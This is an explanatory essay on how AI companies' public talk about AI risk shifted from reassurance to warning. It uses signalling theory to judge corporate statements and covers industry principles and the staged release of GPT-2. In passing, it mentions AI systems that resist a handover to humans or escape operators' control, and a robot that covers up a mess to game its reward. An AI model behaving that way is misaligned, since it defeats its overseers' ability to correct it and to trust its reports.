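# How AI companies went from playing down AI risk to warning about it

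## What a company statement about risk can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have changed how they talk publicly about the dangers of AI. In the late 2010s, large technology firms and the trade associations that lobby for them mostly said the danger was small, distant or already under control. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, some of these companies were calling for slower development while preparing to sell shares to the public. The change was uneven. Some founders had warned about AI before they started their companies, and several firms softened their tone in 2024 and 2025.

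A company's warning about its own product is hard to interpret. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a blog post warning that AI already helps to build AI and that the industry has no way to slow down. The newsletter Memorandum, in *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026), discussed the post alongside the company's filing to go public. Tech Trenches, in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, counted three days between the move to go public and the call to slow down. OpenAI has also filed to go public, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, so investors are now listening to both companies.

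The people who wrote a warning may be worried and would have published it whatever it did to the share price. The warning may also help the company by making its product sound powerful and the company sound like a safe supplier. Talk about risk is positioning when it is chosen for its effect on customers, investors, recruits, rivals or regulators, and a sincere person can engage in it too. Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic throughout but does not call the warnings marketing, because intentions are "the one thing a timeline cannot show you". An outsider can still ask how much more likely a particular statement or act is to come from a worried company than from an unworried one.

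### Who speaks, where, and about which risk

What a statement about AI risk can show depends on who in the AI industry made it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are talking about their own products when they talk about AI risk, and any new rule affects them first. Older technology firms also have search engines, cloud services or office software to protect (Google belongs to both groups). A trade association speaks for many members, so its position is often one they could all accept. An individual engineer who resigns in protest may give up salary and shares, while a chief executive who signs a letter in a personal capacity does not commit the company to anything, even if newspapers report it as the company's view.

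How much a statement shows also depends on where the company makes it. A blog post takes little effort, and the company picks the subject. Witnesses who testify before the US Congress face questions they did not choose, and they risk prosecution if they knowingly lie. Lobbying happens mostly in private and deals with specific clauses of bills, so it is a better guide to what a company wants done about a danger than to whether the company will mention one. Securities filings include warnings to investors, called risk factors. Investors can sue over a serious omission, which gives companies a reason to disclose dangers but also leads lawyers to list everything, including dangers that nobody at the company worries about.

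Companies use the word "risk" for at least four things. Present harms are failures of systems already in use, such as false medical information or buggy code. Misuse is deliberate harm by a user, such as a cyberattack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans; "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of human control. Outside assessors distinguish at least some of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, separates system failures from weaponization by malicious parties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades current harms and existential safety separately.

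A company can acknowledge one of these risks and offer reassurance about another in the same paragraph. Warning about extinction may be less risky for the company than it sounds, and admitting present harms may be riskier. If a company admits that its chatbot gives bad medical advice today, plaintiffs can use the admission in a lawsuit. Saying that some future system might end humanity exposes the company to no obvious lawsuit and hints that it is close to building something enormously powerful.

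### Free statements and costly acts

Economists met a similar problem in hiring. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability at the interview, or even soon after it, as the economist Michael Spence noted in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), and has to rely on imperfect indicators such as education. In Spence's earlier model, from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), schooling can serve as an indicator even if it teaches nothing useful. It only has to be less of a burden for able applicants than for the others, so that the others do not find it worthwhile to get the same schooling.

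Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim, since she would say the same thing either way. If she is tempted to exaggerate only a little, a vague statement can still give the employer some information.

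A company would like lawmakers and recruits to think it responsible whether or not it is worried about AI, so a public letter about AI risk is probably weak evidence that it is worried. But a company that fears an accident shares some interests with regulators, because it wants them to know where the danger lies. Farrell and Rabin also concede in a footnote that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. They advise listeners to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

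Holding back a finished model for several months can show concern about risk better than a letter can, if only a concerned firm would gain by doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to any firm, in easier hiring, loyal customers and friendlier regulators. An unconcerned firm that held back its model would lose 14 in sales, which is more than it would gain from being believed. A concerned firm would lose the same sales, but it also thinks the release might do damage it would regret, and it values avoiding that at 8. Its net loss is therefore 6, which is less than the 10 it would gain.

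The concerned firm gains 10 and loses 6 by delaying its model, a net gain of 4, so it delays. The unconcerned firm would gain 10 but lose 14, a net loss of 4, so it releases the model. A delay therefore shows that a firm is concerned. This makes it a costly signal, an act that reveals concern because an unconcerned company would lose too much by doing it. If the firms could instead sign an open letter and lose nothing, both would sign because each would gain 10, and the signatures wouldn't show which firm was concerned.

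If being believed becomes worth 20, perhaps because governments have started to choose suppliers by their reputation for safety, the unconcerned firm gains 6 by holding back and the concerned firm gains 14, so both do it. The delay is as long and as expensive as before, but it no longer distinguishes the two firms because the reward now exceeds the cost for both. In this example, restraint separates them only while being believed is worth more than 6 and less than 14. Below 6, even the concerned firm releases its model, so a failure to hold back does not prove indifference. The philosopher Rosenstock (2023) describes the same problem in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*: a company can send a cheap signal without changing its behavior much, but it may not survive the competition if it sends an expensive one.

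The collapse at 20 assumes that the audience keeps taking restraint at face value. A shrewder audience would begin to discount it, so holding back would bring in less than 20 and some unconcerned firms would stop doing it. If the value of a reputation rises in proportion to the audience's confidence that a firm is concerned, that confidence settles at 70%, because 70% of 20 is 14, the amount an unconcerned firm loses by holding back. If the audience starts from even odds, this happens when all the concerned firms and about three in seven unconcerned ones hold back. Restraint is then weaker evidence of concern but still some evidence, as is probably true of most signals in practice.

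Probabilities handle the spoiled cases. The rule is short:

odds of concern afterwards = odds of concern before × (share of concerned firms that do it ÷ share of unconcerned firms that do it)

A reader might start out thinking that a company is as likely to be concerned about AI risk as not. If 90% of concerned companies and 80% of unconcerned ones would sign a letter about the risk, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and a signature raises the probability of concern from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of concerned companies but 10% of unconcerned ones would accept a costly delay, the ratio is 6, and accepting the delay raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

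On the same figures, a refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, because it lowers the probability to 33%. If signing and delaying are independent choices, a firm that does both reaches 87%, one point more than for the delay alone. A skeptic who starts at 20% moves to 22% on seeing the signature and to 60% on seeing the delay, and may reasonably remain unconvinced in either case. The rule also doesn't include what an act costs, so even one that costs billions leaves the odds unchanged if both kinds of firm are equally likely to do it.

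### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this theory to AI. It describes four mechanisms that make a signal costly. The political scientist Quek gives the fullest account of them in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which derives the four from two distinctions: whether the cost falls now or later, and whether it depends on what the sender does later.

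Quek also tested how people respond by asking 1,707 American adults in December 2017 about two fictional countries in a dispute over territory. One country threatens war, and sending the threat costs it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely that country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The last three columns give their average ratings.

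| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks its word pays | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: a sender who keeps its word recovers some or all of the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

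A public promise ties a company's hands if the company stands to lose by breaking it, which requires someone to notice the breach and penalize the company. The main examples are safety frameworks, published policies that set out which model abilities call for which safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. It classifies the release as an evasion of the rules.

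Sunk costs can't be recovered. The work behind a system card, a report on a model's abilities and hazards, is close to a sunk cost. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic wrote a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release. Installment costs arrive over time. CSET's example is the revenue Anthropic gave up while it delayed its first chatbot, Claude. Quek points out that some installment costs depend on the sender continuing to bear them. A company can end a delay at any time, for example.

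Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. The sender spends money up front and recovers some of the value if it later does what it said it would. For example, a country that has built bomb shelters suffers less if it goes to war. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards that its framework calls ASL-3, before it had determined that the model required them. A discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes the announcement. The early spending saves the company work later if it intends to apply such safeguards whenever a model needs them, but is wasted if it intends to drop them. The example fits only loosely, because better security also has commercial uses. Three of these four examples come from Anthropic, which suggests that the company signals a lot or that outsiders write about it a lot, but doesn't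 show whether it is sincere.

In Quek's results, a small cost made a threat no more credible than no cost, except when the cost was reducible. For tied hands and sunk costs, credibility rose only when the cost was high, and for installment costs it rose only weakly. A small cost may even suggest a lack of resolve, though the dips in the table are too small to establish that. Surprisingly, 54% of those who read the costless version in the sunk-cost experiment found the threat credible. The participants were members of the public judging one-line descriptions of a war threat, which is quite different from analysts judging a company. The ratings also measure what people believe, which can be wrong. If the pattern carries over, companies get more credit for costless statements than they deserve under the theory.

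CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies also send signals by accident, and cautions that they may count costs differently from governments. OpenAI published a careful system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers liked it. CSET still judged it a weak sign of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors, and Google had created a fast track through its internal reviews. OpenAI did not design the ChatGPT launch as a message about safety, but rivals and customers drew conclusions from it.

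All four mechanisms become less reliable as the stakes rise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. In the power shift problem, a cost that looks large today may be trivial beside what the sender could gain later. In the type shift problem, the sender itself changes, either because new people take over or because the same people adopt new aims. Patell and Guest are particularly doubtful about sunk costs, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one and will bear at least as large a cost to look harmless.

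That last point shows a weakness in the worked example, which assumed that both firms value being believed equally. If the unconcerned firm expects to exploit the trust, say by racing ahead under light regulation, being believed might be worth 16 to it, and it will make a sacrifice of 14 to get there. The comparison with states is limited, since a company remains subject to courts and customers in a way that a dominant state might not. But a frontier developer can grow many times over and take on new owners within a few years, which makes its early sacrifices a poor guide to its present intentions.

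### Five questions for the cases

Whether an unconcerned firm would have accepted the same loss depends on what the company could expect at the time, and outcomes can mislead. In 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic after a contract dispute over military uses of AI, and OpenAI secured its own deal with the Pentagon. PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* reports that consumer interest in Anthropic then surged and that its annualized revenue reached $30 billion. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this while it was losing a government customer, even if its stand looks like good business in hindsight. The dispute may also explain only part of the growth, because Anthropic's coding tool was winning over developers in the same period. Still, a company that already sells itself as the more responsible vendor has more to gain from such a stand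 than its rivals do, so an observer should treat the stand as weaker evidence of concern.

Outsiders also have to be able to check what a company has given up. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for verification by independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, in place of companies "grading their own homework". Without such access, researchers turn loose promises into narrow tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does this for pledges that companies gave the US government and that no law enforces. To earn credit for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, a company needs access controls specific to the weights; general good practice in cloud security does not count. A reward scheme for reporting flaws has to cover the company's flagship model. The Future of Life Institute combines its grading with a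 survey of the companies on topics including whistleblowing policies and outside testing, so part of its evidence still comes from the companies it is assessing. Rosenstock also points out that once companies know that an indicator counts, they have a reason to produce it without the conduct behind it.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that the presence of a second audience can make what a speaker tells the first more credible or less credible. Suppose a company wants legislators to think its models are dangerous, so that they write rules that burden smaller rivals, and wants hospitals to think the same models are dependable. It can tell each group what suits it in private, but exaggerating the danger in public would scare off the hospitals, which gives the company some reason to stay near the truth. A second audience can also make public statements less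 informative, if a company that fears alarming investors says less to everyone. Comparing a company's blog posts, testimony, lobbying and filings is therefore more useful than reading any one of them closely, provided the comparison allows for their different purposes.

Another test is whether the company kept its commitment once it conflicted with commercial interests. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to company safety policies, finds that companies seem to abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had a binding commitment when it was valued at $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was valued at $380 billion. A broken promise is some evidence that the company was never as concerned as it sounded, but a concerned company might also drop a promise because the danger turned out smaller than it feared, or because its restraint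 was pointless while rivals carried on. It helps to know whether the company announced the change before it needed the exemption, and whether it replaced the old promise with anything of similar weight.

If a founder wrote about the dangers of AI before owning any part of an AI company, the share price cannot explain the opinion, though it can explain why the founder repeats it now, and to whom. An early warning is also evidence only about the founder, and companies move away from their founders' views as staff and owners change. A later change of mind is harder to interpret because AI systems improved enormously between 2018 and 2026. An executive who dismissed the danger in 2018 and warned of it in 2023 may have found the warning useful, or may have seen what the newer models could do.

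## Reassurance from large technology firms and trade associations, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, the companies that spoke publicly for the AI industry were mostly large firms with other businesses to protect. These firms and their trade association published several sets of principles for AI. They acknowledged that AI could do harm, but mostly named harms that careful engineering or existing law could plausibly handle, and they presented themselves as already working to address them.

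Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in September 2016, and its members agreed to uphold the eight principles in its *Tenets*. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that represents all five firms, released its AI Policy Principles in October 2017. Microsoft set out its views in a 2018 book, *The Future Computed*. Google published its *AI Principles* in June 2018, after employees revolted over its military work.

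| Document | Dangers named | Dangers left out | Requests to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Loss of privacy, insecure or unreliable systems, breaches of human rights | Job losses, bias, extinction | None |
| ITI (2017) | Bias, misuse, job losses, unsafe systems, loss of human control | Extinction | Caution over new laws and taxes; no forced access to source code; research funding |
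| Microsoft (2018) | Bias, unreliability, loss of privacy, job losses, crime and, in one sentence, loss of control | Extinction | Time before new laws; liability for negligence only; open public datasets; research funding |
| Google (2018) | Bias, unsafe systems, loss of privacy, weapons, surveillance | Job losses, extinction | None |

### Self-policing and caution about new laws

The prospect of regulation gave the Partnership's founders a reason to act together. Four weeks before the launch, Markoff (2016), in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, reported that people in the industry worried regulators would impose rules, and that the companies were trying to set up a body to police themselves. Researchers from the companies were meeting to discuss jobs, transportation and other issues that Markoff called "more tangible" than the existential threat familiar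 from science fiction.

The body they launched would do research and recommend good practice, a softer role than policing. Its founding press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), also said that outsiders would hold half the board seats and that it did not intend to lobby. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) thought the launch was at least partly meant to defuse public fears. Parloff also called the fear of robots ruling the earth irrational, or at least premature, so the industry was not alone in its view.

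Eighteen months later, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, gave Congress a longer list of dangers, which included lost jobs, biased decisions and the manipulation of opinion (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). She also listed the "containment" of AI, safety researchers' term for keeping a system confined, among the topics on which the Partnership hoped to develop good practice, but she did not elaborate.

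ITI asked governments to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede AI (Associations Now, *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles*, 2017). Its president, Dean Garfield, explained that the group had spoken up because it had learned "painful lessons" from staying out of earlier debates about new technology, and because public perception would affect the industry's ability to innovate (MacRumors, 2017).

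ITI's members also accepted that people must be able to control AI systems, but the group discouraged governments from requiring access to source code and algorithms. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, it warned that failing to protect them could create "a significant cyber risk". That may well be true, but without access, outsiders would have had few ways to check whether a company had built the controls it promised.

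In an October 2018 submission on the US government's AI research plan, ITI (2018) repeated its earlier request for caution almost word for word. It asked for voluntary standards, with companies attesting to their own compliance, and added that standards should not "limit the pace of AI innovation". It left out the promise of human control, apart from a footnote linking to the 2017 principles. It did, however, ask the government to fund safety research, which Gizmodo had criticized it for omitting a year earlier. The submission is broadly consistent with the 2017 principles, but both documents were public, so they don't show what ITI's lobbyists said in meetings.

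### Microsoft's case for waiting

Microsoft went into more detail than anyone else about how AI can fail. In one of its examples, a bank's system correctly gives a group of applicants a 70% chance of default. If loan officers read the score as "bad credit risk" and refuse everyone in the group, they turn away the roughly 30% who would have repaid. In another, a system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital learned that patients with asthma die of pneumonia less often than others. This was true, but only because doctors treated them faster. If researchers had not caught the error, the system might have recommended against admitting patients with asthma.

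These acknowledgements of real harms have held up well. Microsoft said much less about more powerful systems. It asked how people could avoid losing "control of our machines" as the machines became more intelligent. Its closest answer was to advise developers to work out when a system should seek human input and how it should hand over control. That helps when a system reaches the limits of its competence and asks for help, but Microsoft did not discuss what to do about a system that resists the handover.

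Microsoft rejected the view that AI needs no regulation, calling it "unrealistic and even misguided", and predicted that criminals would use AI as they had used the postal service and the telegraph. But it wanted companies and others to agree on principles first and then develop good practice, with governments writing rules after that. It expected this to take more than a couple of years and almost certainly less than two decades.

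For injuries in the meantime, Microsoft favored negligence law, under which an injured person has to show that the developer behaved unreasonably. A developer that took ordinary care would owe nothing, even if its system did serious damage. Under strict liability, the main alternative, the developer would pay however careful it had been. Microsoft argued that negligence law encourages reasonable conduct and was already familiar from other software. Both points are fair, but negligence was also the cheaper rule for a company selling AI.

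### Google and Project Maven

Google's principles came out of a dispute with its staff. In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under a program called Project Maven. Employees circulated a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by early April. They also noted that the technology could help the military aim drone strikes.

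Google first responded with reassurance. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The protest continued. Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, put the number of resignations at about a dozen in mid-May, while Kelleher (2018) reported dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Around the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and on June 7 Pichai published the principles.

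Pichai described Google's AI principles as "concrete standards", according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines AI principles*. Google listed seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and ruled out AI for weapons. Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity and training, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, and much of it was, because Google itself would judge which projects were "likely to cause overall harm". But unlike the other three documents, the pledge came with a visible loss, because Google had given up a government contract.

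Google might well have accepted the same loss even if its executives had no concerns about military AI. Thousands of employees had objected, some were leaving, and losing scarce engineers could hurt the company more than losing one contract. The episode is therefore good evidence that Google's staff were worried, particularly those who resigned, but weaker evidence that its executives were. It also concerned what a customer might do with AI, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone at Google expected to lose control of the technology.

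### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using ethical principles, boards and pledges to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. In a report on AI governance, the World Bank lists ethics washing and the non-binding nature of industry commitments as risks of letting industry govern itself.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs a technology ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, made much the same criticism of ITI in 2017. He told Gizmodo that self-regulation was "letting the fox guard the henhouse", because nobody could punish a company that didn't comply. He also noted that companies called AI revolutionary when they talked about its benefits, but told people not to worry because they had it under control.

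Garfield defended the principles, telling CIO Dive that self-regulation did not exclude government. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a co-founder of the Partnership, suggested in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that the Partnership's research could help regulators find the particular uses of AI where rules made sense. Lin himself conceded that a government acting too early might bet on the wrong standards. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned about AI and had no obvious interest in protecting ITI's members, told Gizmodo that regulation would be needed eventually but that more research should come first.

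Microsoft offered the most developed defense, arguing by analogy with privacy that good law begins with general principles. In 1973, a US government department published a set of fair information practices. These shaped later American laws on health and financial records, national laws in Germany and France, and eventually the European Union's 1995 data protection directive.

The same history can be used against Microsoft. The directive came 22 years after the report, and no comprehensive law followed in the United States. In its 2018 submission, 45 years after the principles appeared, ITI complained that the country still had a "patchwork" of privacy policies and asked for a national law. Principles can lead to legislation, but a company that wanted to delay legislation for a generation could make the same argument in good conscience.

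The charge comes closest to fitting ITI's document, since ITI gave up nothing and asked governments to hold back on regulation. It fits Microsoft and Google less well, because Microsoft said that new laws would be necessary and Google gave up revenue. The charge could be true even if everyone was sincere, since an executive can believe in a set of principles and also be glad that they are voluntary.

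### What executives said about the larger fears

The principles did not mention extinction, but some executives openly dismissed the risk. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects their remarks. When an interviewer asked Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped and not something to worry about.

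Zuckerberg's best-known dispute was with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In 2017, Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and asked for regulation before something went wrong. That July, Zuckerberg said in a Facebook live broadcast that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. ITIF (2019), a report from a technology policy institute, cited Musk's remark about civilization as an example of the fear that leads to overcautious policy.

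Zuckerberg and Musk had disagreed about this before. Obsolete retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a 2014 meeting with Facebook researchers, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. If so, the reassurance was positioning, just as a warning chosen to impress investors would be. Facebook lost nothing by telling the public not to worry, and it had reason to do so whatever Zuckerberg believed.

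He may still have believed it. The systems of the time recognized images, played games and predicted traffic, and Microsoft wrote that they could not begin to compete with a child's understanding of the world. President Obama had told *Wired* in 2016 that most people were worrying about their jobs rather than the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines begin improving themselves without human oversight. But in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey's lead researcher, worldspiritsockpuppet, recalls the result in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a history of the people who worried about AI before the companies did.

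### The people already warning

Those people were few at first. According to that account, about twenty of them lived around the southern San Francisco Bay in 2009, and many more commented on blogs. Several people who later founded frontier AI developers belonged to this circle or shared its concerns.

Shane Legg argued in his 2008 doctoral thesis that people should prepare for highly intelligent machines well before they arrived. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong he named AI as his number one risk for the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

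In October 2013, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky was one of the earliest writers on that risk. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei did not yet work in technology. Alexander chose his examples to support his argument, but the date is a matter of record.

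In 2016, while at Google, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with colleagues there and at other institutions. The paper describes five ways a machine-learning system can cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it finish faster, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on not seeing one. The paper set superintelligence aside and argued that such accidents deserved study in any case, which placed it between playing down AI risk and warning about it.

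In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator and later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post soon afterwards, he argued that governments should regulate its development, more than two years before ITI asked them to be careful about doing so. That June he said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". According to Obsolete, he was helping to found an AI company at the time.

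OpenAI turned the concern into a formal commitment in April 2018, while Google's staff were signing their letter. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No large technology firm had offered anything comparable. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so an outsider could hardly ever have shown that it had broken the promise.

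Even at OpenAI, not everyone shared the worry. In 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to executives that the company help build a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to fundraising and the question "How do we win?"

Of the five questions, this period is most informative about whether founders warned about AI before they owned part of an AI company. Legg, Amodei and Altman all did, which counts in favor of their sincerity at the time. Musk did not, since he had already invested in DeepMind when he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, a remark the Future of Life Institute records. The other questions can be answered only in part, and the period is too short to show whether anyone would keep a promise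 that went against their interests.

### A change of speakers

The industry therefore had two traditions by 2018, and people moved between them. Francesca Rossi of IBM helped to found the Partnership while serving as a scientific adviser to the Future of Life Institute. DeepMind was also a founding member, and its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote the company's announcement. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) referred to "challenging ethical issues" but named no severe danger. The joint documents may have been so mild partly because companies with different fears had to agree on the wording.

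Comparing ITI's statements in 2017 with the extinction warnings that laboratory heads gave in 2023 can mislead, because they came from mostly different people. Much of the change happened because OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic replaced the older firms as the public face of AI. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Obsolete found that Musk was still the only current head of a very large technology company to say explicitly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Some executives at the older firms did change what they said, however. In April 2023, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that one possible downside of AI was that humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing".

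## Holding back a product as dangerous, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Ten months later it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, held back the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement while at OpenAI.

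Withholding a model can cost a company far more than publishing a set of principles, so doing so could be better evidence of concern than most of what the older technology firms offered between 2016 and 2018. How much better depends on what each company gave up and what it got in return.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 can continue any passage a user supplies by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the training data and training code.

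OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who had such a system at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

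In May, OpenAI formalized the decision as a procedure called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Possible misuse, with samples of the model's writing |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
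| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, how soon others might publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already released. It also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute.

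Some of their results were worrying. In one group of readers in the Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. The Middlebury researchers then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

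OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but most of the articles it flagged could still be by people. Suppose 1% of articles come from the model and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those by people. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 from the model and 495 from people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI accepted that such a detector could not work alone.

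OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Others had also released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This finding was weaker than it sounds, because the half-size model had been public for less than three months and few people had had access to the full one.

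Critics complained of hype. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare around GPT-2, while Clark spoke of setting a precedent. Researchers at Etzioni's institute had helped build a similar generator, Grover, and at first withheld its larger versions too. Press coverage made OpenAI's warning sound stronger. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI, but the phrase does not appear in the company's announcement.

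Other researchers objected to the secrecy, which seemed at odds with OpenAI's name. Without the full model and its training data, they could not properly check OpenAI's results or look for flaws it had missed. OpenAI replied that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated what to publish, and that AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but also describes how easily it can fail: when Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator in 2022, the model's weights leaked after 12 days.

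The GPT-2 release is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was concerned about risk. OpenAI was not yet selling language models, so it gave up little or no revenue, and it gained a great deal of attention. Both the February and November posts ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But if OpenAI had wanted only attention, it could have stopped at the February announcement. Instead, it spent nine months studying misuse and publishing results that did not make its decision to release the model look good.

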